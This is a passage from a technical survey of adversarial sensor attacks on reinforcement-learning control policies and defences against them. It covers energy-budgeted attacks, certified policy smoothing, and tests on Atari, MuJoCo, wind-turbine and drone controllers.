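where s′ is the next state. The minimum assumes that the adversary will cause the worst available action at every later step. Liang and colleagues prove that the solution is the exact worst-case value of a fixed deterministic policy under any ℓp limit, so it also covers an instantaneous energy bound. For the cart with α = 0.1, A_adv contains every force within 0.2 of the correct one. An amplitude bound of ε = 0.1 widens this to 0.27.

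The critic can learn from stored steps, so it requires no extra runs. For a neural policy, however, the method can only use convex relaxation to find a set that contains A_adv. With several motors, this set may include combinations of motor commands that no single reading could cause. For example, if one motor follows a reading and another follows its negative, they push in opposite directions, but computing a separate range for each allows both to push the same way. The exact solution for this larger set is a lower bound on the worst-case value, but a trained critic only approximates it and provides no certificate.

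WocaR-RL favours actions that this critic rates highly. It also adds the SA penalty, weighted at each state by the difference between the highest and lowest action values. In Pong, for example, this weight is high when the ball is near the paddle.

The Atari tests allowed an error of 3/255 per pixel, or a norm of up to 0.99 for one 84 × 84 frame. In BankHeist, the PA-AD attack cut an ordinary DQN's score from 1,308 to 102. WocaR-RL scored 1,220 without an attack and 754 under PA-AD, while SA-DQN scored 489 under the same attack. Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-RL's worst-case reward on Walker2d was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's, with about half the samples and half the training time.

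Later tests make it less clear how much the critic contributes. When Andam and colleagues ran WocaR-RL without the SA penalty, its reward on HalfCheetah fell from 5,666 to −89 under the strongest attack. One likely reason is that the critic's term favours actions that lead to safer states but does not directly shrink the set of actions an adversary can cause. Liang and colleagues had found that their method still beat ATLA on Hopper without the penalty, but they tested fewer attackers.

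### An adversary with a preference for plausible noise

All of these methods use a hard limit. The softly constrained adversary of Nakanishi and colleagues instead pays for departing from an assumed noise distribution p, and chooses its own distribution ν to minimise

E[ Q(s, π(s + ξ)) ] + τ·D_KL(ν‖p)

where the expectation is over ξ drawn from ν, and τ sets the price. The solution is

ν(ξ) ∝ p(ξ) · exp( −Q(s, π(s + ξ))/τ )

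This makes harmful noise more likely than under p but keeps implausible noise rare.

If p is Gaussian with variance σ² in every channel, this is a penalty on energy. The logarithm of p falls by ‖ξ‖₂²/(2σ²), so the adversary incurs a penalty of τ/(2σ²) per unit of energy, reduced if it behaves randomly. If we measure harm as reward lost per second, the penalty per unit of energy for the cart under its optimal policy must exceed the threshold of 4 derived earlier. At a penalty of 8, the best attack doubles the noise's variance along the worst direction and leaves it unchanged along the harmless one, which raises the mean energy from 2σ² to 3σ².

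Nakanishi and colleagues approximate this adversary by drawing N candidates from p and choosing one at random, favoring those that lower Q more. This is easy to compute but finds weak attacks when there are many sensors. The best of 100 Gaussian candidates has a component of about 2.5σ along the most harmful direction, while the typical norm is σ√n. An attacker who put that whole norm into the most harmful direction could shift the observation 1.3 times as far along it on Hopper, which has 11 readings, and almost eight times as far on Humanoid, which has 376. A second version applies a gradient attack with a fixed probability and uniform noise the rest of the time, both confined to a box.

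The softly constrained adversary works with off-policy algorithms, which reuse stored steps from earlier policies. ATLA's adversary can't do this because it learns from runs of the current policy, which become outdated when the policy changes. The softly constrained adversary uses the current policy and critic to calculate a new attack for each stored state, so it needs no extra interaction with the machine. Nakanishi and colleagues built it on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions.

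### Estimating attacked reward from ordinary runs

Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, reuses the runs that PPO has already collected. Convex relaxation gives each recorded action a pessimistic probability π_wc, as in Radial. Importance sampling then reweights each run by

the product over all steps of π_wc(a|s)/π(a|s)

A run gets a smaller weight if the attack makes its actions less likely. Training can maximise the reweighted reward or penalise the gap between it and the ordinary reward. Because each run's weight is the product of its per-step weights, the estimate accounts for later steps, unlike the SA penalty.

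The multiplication also makes the estimate unstable. If an attack makes each recorded action 1% less likely, a run of 1,000 steps has a weight of about 0.00004. Andam and colleagues use short windows of each run, normalise the weights, and raise the noise limit gradually until three quarters of the way through training. The estimate is also approximate, because the method computes π_wc separately for each action. The resulting probabilities generally do not add up to one, so they do not describe an actual policy.

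They trained policies with six methods for 2 million steps each and attacked every policy with 2,328 learned attackers. Each entry gives the reward without an attack, followed by the lowest reward under any attacker. The bounds ε correspond to norm limits ε√n of 0.62, 0.25 and 0.21.

| Method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
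| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL, no SA penalty | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the highest worst-case reward on every task, but its reward without an attack was the lowest on Hopper and the second lowest on Walker2d. With a batch size close to the others', it took 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO. Two adaptive penalties from the previous section, RaC-SA on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial on Walker2d, did better against equally many attackers.

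ATLA did worse in this comparison than its reputation suggests, partly because Zhang and colleagues had combined it with the SA penalty and a network that has memory. This comparison left out the penalty and used only small networks without memory.

Robustness also declined quickly beyond the limit used in training. On Walker2d, doubling ε from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the largest possible energy per step from 0.043 to 0.17. Under the RS attack, Advis's reward fell from 3,190 to 910.

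### Why a few attackers are not enough

The strength of a learned attacker depends on its settings, such as its learning rate. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defended policies. They compared the strongest 5% of combinations for each policy, about 22, and found little overlap between policies. Settings tuned to break one policy were often ineffective against another.

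This undermines the common shortcut of tuning the attackers on one policy and reusing the settings on the rest. The policy used for tuning faces the strongest attacks, so the others may look more robust than they are. Earlier studies typically tried between 30 and about 200 attackers per policy. If only 1% of settings produce a devastating attacker, a random sample of 30 settings includes none of them 74% of the time, while a sample of 432 includes none about 1% of the time.

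The ranking of policies also depends on how the results are summarised. In one comparison of five policies, the policy with the highest mean and median reward over all attackers failed catastrophically against some of them. The minimum reward avoids this problem but depends on a single attacker. Averaging the reward over the worst few percent of attackers is a compromise. On Walker2d, Advis beat the SA penalty when this average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and lost when it covered more.

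Random search did not match the full grid with less compute. Against PA-ATLA, random samples of 7 to 56 settings for the RS attack never found a stronger attacker than the grid did, although larger samples came closer.

Errors in shared code can also distort comparisons. Andam and colleagues found that, early in training, the original code for the SA penalty added too little random noise to its search for bad readings. Because the gradient is zero at the true reading, the search could hardly leave it. Most later programs built on this code and inherited the error.

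### Perturbations correlated in time

Many real sensor errors change gradually. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, give the example of a laser aimed at a car's camera that slowly brightens, so that the car steers further and further off course. They limit how much the perturbation may change from one step to the next:

‖ξₜ − ξₜ₋₁‖ ≤ dₜ, where dₜ = dₜ₋₁ + c‖ξₜ₋₁‖

and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The permitted change dₜ can grow but never shrink. This makes the rule weaker than it looks when the perturbation also has a fixed limit. Two perturbations inside an energy ball of radius α can differ by at most 2α. At full strength dₜ grows by cα per step, so after at most 2/c steps the rule no longer restricts anything. For c = 0.1 this takes 20 steps.

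TCRL addresses tasks with a safety cost as well as a reward. Its critic follows the same idea as WocaR-RL's but estimates the highest cost an adversary could cause. The printed training formula takes a minimum where the definition requires a maximum, so implementations need to correct it. TCRL also limits how strongly successive rewards correlate and how fast their distribution changes, which is meant to stop an attacker from learning the reward pattern. The attacker in the experiments used critics rather than past rewards, so they don't directly test whether the limits work this way.

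The tests used a simulated ball and car, each of which had to circle a hazard or run between boundaries. All attackers had the same amplitude bound. The table shows each method's safety cost under the time-correlated attack. For two methods, a second number gives the highest cost across all five test conditions, which were the time-correlated attack, three other attacks, and no attack.

| Task | Trained with random noise | Trained against a cost attack | TCRL |
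|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 72.8 | 25.3 / 25.3 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Ball, run | 140.4 | 29.3 / 29.3 | 1.6 / 6.6 |
| Car, circle | 38.4 | 2.8 / 5.4 | 2.4 / 7.6 |
| Car, run | 34.5 | 0.36 / 0.44 | 0.18 / 0.72 |

Xu and colleagues report that TCRL cuts the safety cost by a factor of up to 190. That figure is relative to the policy trained on random noise, in the last row of the table. In the same row, the adversarially trained policy has a safety cost of 0.36 and TCRL has 0.18, a difference within the variation between runs.

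A simpler attack that maximises the estimated cost also did more damage to TCRL than the time-correlated attack on all four tasks. TCRL's highest cost was lower than that of the adversarially trained policy with the ball but higher with the car. TCRL earned more reward under the time-correlated attack than without an attack, although the attacker was trying to lower it. The attacker was evidently far from optimal against this policy, so the results provide little evidence of how TCRL would perform under the worst correlated perturbation.

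### Is worst-case training too cautious?

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, object that most policies will rarely face the adversary they were trained against. An attacker must get past the protection around the sensors, may only be able to alter a few readings, and may lack the computing power to find the optimal attack. A policy trained for the worst case then earns less reward without any benefit in return.

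Often no single policy is best against every attack. The cart's softer controller from the previous section withstands a long constant error better than the optimal controller does, but copes worse with an error that cycles every ten seconds. An operator who knew the attack could choose the better controller. Liu and colleagues propose to learn the choice during use. Their method, PROTECTED, trains a small set of policies in advance and keeps a weight for each:

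1. At the start of each run, choose a policy at random according to the weights.
2. Use it for the whole run and record the total reward.
3. Raise the weights of policies that have earned more, correcting for how often each one was chosen.

Training adds a policy to the set only if it is not dominated, meaning that no random mixture of the policies already in the set does at least as well against every attacker. Liu and colleagues prove that a finite set can always contain a best response to every attacker, but some problems need a very large set.

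The measure of success is regret, the reward lost compared with always using the policy that would have been best in hindsight. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep regret low in every problem if it competes with all possible policies. Their counterexample requires false readings that confuse states with very different dynamics and rewards, so it may not apply to small sensor errors. With K policies, runs of H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the average regret after T runs is at most

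2H·√(K log K / T) + gap

where the gap is the most that a policy outside the set could gain against any one attacker. For five policies, the first term is 18% of the maximum reward after 1,000 runs and takes about 12,900 runs to fall to 5%. Adaptation may be faster in practice, but the guarantee is of little use for a machine that runs only a few times.

The method also changes policy only between runs. An attacker could wait until a fragile policy has a high weight and then attack. The weights would shift after some bad runs, and the average regret could still be low. Those bad runs are acceptable for a robot that can start again after a fall, but not for a machine that a single one would destroy.

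## One energy budget for a whole episode

Most of the attackers so far had a new energy budget at every step. An adversary with a total energy E for the whole episode must also decide when to use it, and can save energy for the moments when a sensor error does the most harm.

### Remaining energy as part of the state

The best perturbation now depends on how much energy the adversary has left. Let e be this remaining energy, and let V(s, e) be the reward still to come under the optimal adversary. Then

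V(s, e) = min over ξ with ‖ξ‖₂² ≤ e of 𝔼[ R(s, a) + γV(s′, e − ‖ξ‖₂²) ]

where 𝔼 is the expected value, the policy picks a from the reading s + ξ, and s′ is the next true state. The run starts with e = E. If it has a fixed length, the state must also include the number of steps left. A second limit of α per step only changes the constraint to ‖ξ‖₂² ≤ min(e, α²).

The adversary again faces an ordinary decision process, with one extra number, e, in its state. A learned attacker such as SA-RL therefore needs only two changes. Its network takes e as an additional input, and the projection limits each perturbation's norm to √e instead of α.

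The rate at which V falls as e grows is the harm that each extra unit of saved energy can do later. The adversary should use more energy now only if that would do more harm than saving it. For the cart under its optimal controller, V(s, e) = V(s) − 4e, so an extra unit of energy lowers V by 4 at any point in the episode.

Consider a warehouse robot that collects one parcel in each of two aisles and then drives up a loading ramp. Each parcel earns a reward of 1 and the ramp earns 10. A false reading with an energy of 1 makes the robot miss a parcel. On the ramp the robot has clear markings to steer by, so the adversary needs an energy of 3 to make it drive off the edge. Solving the recursion backwards, without discounting, gives the reward still to come:

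| Energy left | Before the ramp | Before the second aisle | Before the first aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With E = 3, an adversary that spends 1 at each step makes the robot miss both parcels but can't harm it on the ramp, which leaves a reward of 10. An adversary that waits for the ramp leaves only 2. A test with an instantaneous bound of α = 1 allows the same total energy over the three steps but would miss the ramp attack. The harm can also grow abruptly with the budget. In the table, raising the budget from 2 to 3 cuts the remaining reward from 10 to 2.

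### Attacks that save their budget

Solving the recursion exactly is impractical for a policy that reads images. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler rule to decide when to spend. Their attack on a DQN does the following at each step:

1. It computes the value Q of every action at the true observation.
2. It lists the actions whose value is at least λ_Q below the best one. If there are none, it leaves the reading alone.
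3. For each action on the list, it runs projected gradient descent within the remaining energy and stops as soon as the network would choose that action.
4. Among the actions it can cause, it picks the one with the lowest value and subtracts the energy used. If it can't cause any of them, it saves everything.

Stopping early in step 3 saves energy because any further push would not change the action. The threshold λ_Q plays the same role as the value of saved energy in the recursion. In the warehouse, the attack skips both aisles and strikes on the ramp when the threshold is 2, but wastes two thirds of its budget on parcels when the threshold is 0.5.

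A fixed threshold can't account for how much energy remains or what happens later in the episode, so Kumar and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the most harmful one at each budget. For DDPG, whose actions are continuous, the attack instead minimises Q(o, π(o + ξ)) + λ‖ξ‖₂², where o is the true observation and λ is a fixed penalty per unit of energy.

Kumar and colleagues' policies often read several recent observations at once. The adversary may alter each observation only when it first arrives, and the altered version stays in the policy's memory. The energy used to alter one observation can therefore affect several decisions. In the balancing task Cartpole, a policy that read five observations was much more vulnerable than one that read only the latest. The researchers suspect this is because the network's input was larger, with 20 numbers instead of four.

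### Budgets for actions and for probabilities

Other researchers have spread a budget over time for other kinds of disturbance. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, alter the policy's actions, as a compromised motor would. Their look-ahead attack simulates the next H steps in a copy of the environment, computes a harmful change for each step, and scales the sequence down to fit one budget. It applies only the first change, then plans again with the remaining budget. With the same resources, this did significantly more damage than an attack that treated each step separately.

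The printed procedure subtracts the norm of each change from the budget, but an energy limit requires subtracting squared norms. After a change of norm 0.5, a budget of norm 1 should have √0.75, or about 0.87, left, but the procedure leaves only 0.5. Anyone who adapts the attack to sensor noise without correcting this will underestimate the attack's strength.

In *ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021), the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a factor. The product of the factors for the states that actually occur during the run may not exceed a budget η. The adversary's state includes the remaining budget, as in the recursion above. If the adversary makes a next state 1.5 times as likely and that state occurs, the remaining budget is divided by 1.5. If it makes a state half as likely and that state still occurs, the remaining budget doubles.

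Under this budget, a fixed policy's expected reward against the optimal adversary equals its average reward over the worst 1/η of ordinary runs, called the conditional value-at-risk. With η = 20, the adversary can at most turn every run into one of the worst 5%. An adversary that alters sensor readings is not limited in this way, because it can cause actions that the policy would never take on its own. The defence below imposes a similar limit by making the readings random.

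### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues defend a policy by having the controller add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in every channel, to the reading at each step before the policy receives it. The adversary can still shift the readings, but this only changes how likely each noisy reading is.

Suppose the smoothed policy reaches a chosen total reward with probability p when nobody attacks it. Then under any attack with total energy E, it reaches that reward with probability at least

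Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − √E/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. If √E is half of σ, the bound is Φ(1.145), or about 0.87. The table gives other cases:

| √E/σ | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

The formula does not depend on the number of sensors or the length of the run, and the proof does not depend on the details of the network or the machine. The proof also covers policies with memory, but it requires the adversary to choose each perturbation before the controller draws the noise for that step. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can predict the noise or alter the reading after the controller has added the noise.

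Nobody knows p exactly, so the engineer estimates it from unattacked runs. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs per task and a confidence level of 95%. Even if every run succeeds, the engineer can conclude only that p is at least 0.9997 at that confidence level, and the guaranteed probability then falls to one half at √E = 3.43σ.

For tasks with a graded score, the same bound applies to every possible score at once, and adding up the results gives a lower bound on the average reward. The runs must come from the environment where the policy will work, so a certificate from a simulator doesn't carry over to a real machine that behaves differently. On a real machine, 10,000 runs of ten seconds would take 28 hours, not counting resets.

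### An adversary that reacts to the noise

Researchers first developed this kind of guarantee, called randomised smoothing, for image classifiers. In that setting, the attacker chooses one perturbation before the noise is drawn, so the attack moves the centre of a Gaussian distribution without changing its shape. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) then identifies the worst case. Among all sets of outcomes that have probability p without the attack, the set that loses the most probability under attack contains the points where the ratio of attacked to unattacked probability density is below some cut-off. For two Gaussians of the same shape, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which gives the formula above.

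A control loop breaks this argument. The noise added at the first step influences the policy's action, and the adversary can see that action before it chooses the next perturbation. It might raise the second reading whenever the first noise was positive and lower it otherwise. The attacked readings then no longer follow a single shifted Gaussian, and the classifier proof does not apply. Kumar and colleagues therefore prove an adaptive version of the lemma:

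1. Random choices don't help the adversary. After any history, at least one definite perturbation does as much harm as a random choice among several.
2. An adversary with energy left over can add it to the last perturbation. In the worst case this only lowers the probability of success.
3. The proof compares the probability of a complete run with and without the attack. The machine reacts to a given noisy reading in the same way in both cases, so its own probabilities cancel and only the Gaussian terms remain.
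4. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the length of a perturbation matters. The proof can therefore move the energy of the last perturbation into the step before it without changing the worst-case probability.
5. Repeating this puts the entire budget into one sensor channel at the first step. The two distributions are then ordinary Gaussians whose centres lie √E apart.

Reacting to the noise therefore gives the adversary no advantage in the worst case over all policies and environments, but it may help a great deal against a particular policy, as waiting did in the warehouse.

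No better bound is possible from p, E and σ alone. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-step game in which the policy wins if a noisy reading stays below a cut-off. They set the cut-off so that the policy wins with probability p without an attack. An adversary that adds √E to the reading lowers this probability to exactly the value in the formula.

A limit on each step would not improve the bound. If the outcome depends on the sum of T noisy readings, one per step, a constant error α shifts the sum by αT. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each reading gives the sum a standard deviation of σ√T. The shift is therefore α√T/σ standard deviations, which equals √E/σ for the same total energy E = α²T.

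The bound can still be very loose for tasks in which early mistakes have little effect later. Suppose an episode has 20 independent rounds, each decided by a single noisy reading and won with probability 0.95 without an attack, and the adversary's budget is √E = 2σ. The certificate must allow for the whole budget in every round, so it guarantees an average of 36% wins. But the adversary can use the budget only once, and even its best plan, dividing the budget evenly across the rounds, leaves 88% wins.

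Kumar and colleagues encountered this problem in Pong. They obtained a useful certificate for a single round, which ends with the first goal. For the full game, which continues until one player has 21 goals, the guaranteed performance was worse than what an undefended policy achieved under attack.

### Certified and attacked rewards

Their tests covered one-round Pong, the Atari game Freeway, Cartpole, and Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. All the policies were also trained with noise. The smoothed policy's certified reward holds against every attack within the budget. In one-round Pong and Cartpole, it was higher than the measured reward of an undefended policy under the budget-saving attack.

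The smoothed policies did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the gap came from loose certificates or a weak attack. A smoothed policy is hard to attack because the attacker has to target an average over possible noise (128 samples in these tests), while the policy acts on a single draw.

Later work suggests caution about such results. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun and colleagues attacked smoothed policies with an amplitude bound of 0.05 per pixel, using both ordinary projected gradient descent and a version that adds the smoothing noise when computing the gradient. In Freeway, the smoothed policy scored 32.0 out of 34.0 under the ordinary attack and 6.6 under the adapted one. In RoadRunner, another Atari game, the scores were 17,740 and 0.

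### Smoothed policies that lose less reward

The noise also makes the policy's task harder, even without an attack. When Sun and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.1 to an existing DQN, its Pong score fell from 21.0 to −20.8, almost the lowest possible.

Their remedy, S-DQN, places a second network in front of the DQN to remove the noise. This denoiser learns to reconstruct the true image and to help the DQN estimate values accurately, while the DQN stays fixed. In use, the controller makes several noisy copies of each image, finds the action the DQN would choose for each denoised copy, and takes the most common one.

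The table shows average scores over five games. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.05, which permits a norm of 4.2 for one 84 × 84 frame. The certified scores are for a single energy budget covering the whole run of 2,500 frames.

| Game | σ | DQN | DQN with noise | S-DQN | S-DQN, strongest attack | Certified, √E = 0.05 | Certified, √E = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.1 | 21.0 | −20.8 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 18 | 14 |
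| Freeway | 0.1 | 34.0 | 22.2 | 34.0 | 6.6 | 31 | 28 |
| RoadRunner | 0.05 | 48,320 | 29,640 | 47,480 | 0 | 32,215 | 18,001 |

The denoiser recovered almost all of the lost score. Under the same attack, an ordinary DQN scored −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway and 0 in RoadRunner, so S-DQN did far better in Pong, slightly better in Freeway and no better in RoadRunner. When Sun and colleagues built S-DQN on a network already trained for robustness with Radial, it kept a score of 11,220 in RoadRunner.

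The certified figures match a bound on the median score, so the policy should reach them in at least half of all attacked games. They apply to a version of the policy that uses one noisy copy per step instead of a vote. Sun and colleagues prove the bound only for perturbations fixed in advance, but the adaptive lemma extends it to adversaries that react.

The last figure for RoadRunner lacks statistical support. At √E = 0.25, or 5σ, the median bound is a score that an unattacked policy falls below in fewer than one run in three million, but it was estimated from 1,000 runs. The published numbers are consistent with interpolation between the two lowest scores in those runs. With 95% confidence, 1,000 runs can support a median bound only up to √E = 2.75σ, or about 0.14 in RoadRunner. At √E = 0.25, they guarantee only about a 1% chance that the policy under attack reaches the lowest observed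 score.

PPO policies tolerate noise better, so S-PPO needs no denoiser. It trains the policy with noise from the start, and each action is the median of the policy's actions for several noisy copies of the observation. The next table shows the median training run of 15, with its reward without an attack and its lowest reward under four attacks. The noise level was σ = 0.2, and the attacks could change each normalised reading by up to 0.075. The ℓ2 norm of the change was therefore at most 0.31 per step on Walker2d and 0.25 on Hopper.

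| Policy | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 4,301 / 275 | 3,321 / 695 |
| Ordinary PPO with noise | 3,582 / 401 | 3,211 / 707 |
| SA penalty | 4,329 / 718 | 2,772 / 1,087 |
| S-PPO | 4,552 / 944 | 3,583 / 995 |
| S-PPO with SA penalty | 4,566 / 4,026 | 2,894 / 1,523 |

Adding noise only at test time hardly improved robustness. Training with noise helped, and combining it with the SA penalty helped most, although on Hopper the combination lowered the reward when there was no attack. On Walker2d, the combination's certified median reward fell only slightly, from 4,496 at √E = 0.063 to 4,420 at √E = 0.316. A version of S-PPO trained against a learned adversary had a higher certified reward at the smaller budget, 4,781, but only 1,746 at the larger one.

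### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

An average or a median can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify an exponential utility instead:

U = (1/β) log 𝔼[exp(βG)], with β < 0

where G is the total reward. For small β, U is about the average of G plus β/2 times its variance, so a more negative β penalises unpredictable results more heavily. At β = −1, a policy that always earns 0.8 has a utility of 0.8. One that earns 1 in 80% of runs and nothing in the rest has the same average but a utility of only 0.70.

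Li and colleagues limit the norm of the perturbations over the whole run. For the ℓ2 norm, this limit is the budget √E. They replace the set of possible attacks with a larger set containing every distribution of runs within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked distribution. Finding the worst distribution in this set is a convex problem with two unknowns, and sampled runs supply the data.

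The derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Under an energy budget, this assumption loses no generality, because the adaptive lemma shows that no other way of using the energy can create a larger distance. Policy smoothing also provides such a certificate directly. It limits the probability that the reward falls below any given threshold, which is enough to bound any utility that increases with reward.

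More usefully, Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of β and compared their certificates. Moderately risk-averse training generally led to higher certified rewards than ordinary training, even when the certificate was for the plain average, but too much risk aversion lowered them again. In the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, certificates improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and worsened at −0.8.

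A possible explanation comes from a machine-replacement problem in which wear is measured from 0 to 10 and the policy repairs the machine once the reading passes a threshold. Repair costs 2 before the last stage of wear and 5 after that. Risk-averse policies repair earlier, so a moderate error in the reading is less likely to delay a repair until the cost has risen. Very cautious policies repair so early that the cost of the extra repairs outweighs this benefit.

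This problem also provides the most reliable evidence, because its noise level was σ = 0.5 and the budgets stayed below 1, or 2σ. In Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05 and the budgets covered the same range, up to 20σ, where no certificate from sampled runs can be informative. The printed formula for the statistical distance under an ℓ2 limit is also correct only at σ = 0.5. It uses log(θ)/(2√E) instead of σ·log(θ)/√E, where θ is a parameter of the distance. At smaller σ, the printed version makes the distance too small and the certificate too optimistic, so implementations need the corrected term.

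### What a certified budget allows at each step

If the adversary spreads an energy budget E evenly over all T steps of an episode, it can use a noise norm of only α = √(E/T) at each step. The largest certified budget for Walker2d in the results above was E = 0.1 (√E = 0.316), which allows α = 0.01 over 1,000 steps. The attacks on the same policies could use a norm of 0.31 at every step, so the certificate for the whole episode covers about as much energy as those attacks could use in a single step.

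In Pong, √E = 0.25 over 2,500 frames gives α = 0.005. Spreading this evenly over the 7,056 pixels of a frame changes each pixel by 0.015 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If the adversary used the entire budget on one frame, it could change every pixel by about three quarters of a grey level, or a single pixel by a quarter of its full range. The protective noise has a norm of about 8.4 in every frame, more than 30 times the adversary's norm for the whole game.

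Adding more noise does not solve the problem. For a fixed level of protection, √E is proportional to σ, so α is proportional to σ/√T. The amplitude-bounded attacks on Hopper can reach a norm of 7.9 over a whole run. Certifying the policy against that much energy with √E = σ would require noise almost eight times as large as the normal variation of each reading, which would make the sensors useless to the policy.

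Guarantees for single steps can cover larger perturbations. For S-DQN, Sun and colleagues also computed how far an adversary can move one frame without changing the action that wins the vote. In Pong the average was a norm of 0.062, about 12 times the α from the whole-game certificate. But this guarantee covers only the action at that step. Because 0.062 is an average, a smaller perturbation is enough to change the action on some frames, and an adversary that has saved its energy can wait for one of them.

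## Tests on wind farms, aircraft, power grids and robots

In five studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers attacked policies through specific sensors, such as a wind vane or a satellite receiver. They all capped the size of each sensor's error rather than the energy of the perturbation, and some also limited how fast the error could change or how long it could last.

### Slow errors on a wind farm

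A wind turbine leaves a wake of slower air that reduces the power of any turbine behind it. Turning the front turbine slightly out of the wind reduces its own power but can steer the wake past the rear one. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained PPO controllers to choose these angles, called yaw offsets, for two simulated turbines. Every 10 seconds the controller receives the wind speed, wind direction, yaw and power at each turbine, along with the ten previous readings. Its reward is the farm's power compared with its power without steering.

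The adversary can alter all of these readings, by up to 4 m/s, 10°, 20° and 0.5 MW respectively. Each error starts at zero and can change by at most a tenth of its limit per step, so it needs at least 100 seconds to reach full size. A false wind direction also shifts the yaw reading, so that reading can be wrong by up to 30°.

One controller was trained only on ordinary noise, made up of a constant bias within the same limits and Gaussian noise on wind speed and direction. Under the worst adversary in the final comparison, the farm produced 39% less power than with no steering. In one attack, the rear turbine's power reading fell to zero, and the controller commanded yaw offsets that would probably have broken a real turbine.

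Quick and colleagues tried three kinds of adversarial training. In an "arms race", the controller and the adversary train in turn, each against the other's latest version. A variant of the arms race picks the controller's opponent at random from all earlier adversaries and ordinary noise. In self-play, the controller and the adversary learn at the same time. The arms race produced the most robust controller, which still gained 7.9% over no steering under the worst adversary in the comparison.

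That comparison included only the strongest adversary from each kind of training. During the arms race, adversaries consistently beat the controllers they had trained against, so a new adversary trained against the winner would probably do more harm. Some controllers also lost earlier skills, and the one from round 9 no longer worked properly with accurate readings. Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

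Quick and colleagues also tested a controller that calculates yaw offsets from a physical model of the wake. The turbines apply these offsets relative to the true wind direction, so false readings can remove the gain from steering but can't cause a loss, according to the paper. This protection doesn't need adversarial training, but it requires one measurement of wind direction that the adversary can't alter.

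### Aircraft that share their positions

A GPS error can spread from one aircraft to its neighbours. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) simulates delivery drones on two routes that cross and later merge. All the drones use the same PPO policy, which keeps them apart by adjusting their speed once a second. Each drone gets its own position from GPS and the others' positions from their broadcasts, which also rely on GPS.

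The adversary can shift each position coordinate by up to 60 m, each speed by up to 2 m/s and each heading by up to 5°. The position shifts can change the apparent distance between two drones by up to 170 m, which is more than the 100 m separation below which a near collision is counted. False readings appear at each step with probability R, independently of earlier steps, so the adversary cannot choose when to attack.

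To find a harmful reading quickly, Zongo and colleagues look for the one with the lowest value V. Their answer is the sign formula for an amplitude bound, with a separate limit κᵢ for each reading:

ξᵢ = −κᵢ sign(gᵢ)

The derivative of V with respect to reading i is gᵢ, and V falls by about Σκᵢ|gᵢ|. If the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, the resulting estimate of the lowest V is off by at most ½L‖κ‖₂². Under an energy limit, the error is at most ½Lα² by the same argument.

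A network built from piecewise-linear units has a gradient that jumps, so no finite L exists at the jumps. For this case, Zongo and colleagues give the weaker bound G‖κ‖₂, where G is the largest change in the gradient within the perturbation set.

These bounds do not measure harm to the aircraft. The same attack on V barely hurt the Walker2d policy in earlier tests, so even an accurate formula for the lowest V can produce a weak attack.

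The defence starts from an ordinary policy and uses its frozen value function to generate false readings, computing one gradient for each. A second policy then trains on a mixture of true and false readings. One penalty discourages it from acting differently on true and false readings, and another keeps it close to the ordinary policy when the readings are true. Without the second penalty, near collisions were frequent even when R was zero.

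| | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions stay close to zero up to | R ≈ 0.25 | R ≈ 0.35 |
| Near collisions per run at R = 0.95 | about 18 | about 5 |

With accurate readings, both policies were about equally safe. The defence helped most when nearly all readings were false, and it raised the tolerable share of false readings only from about 25% to 35%. Zongo and colleagues did not compare it with any other robust method.

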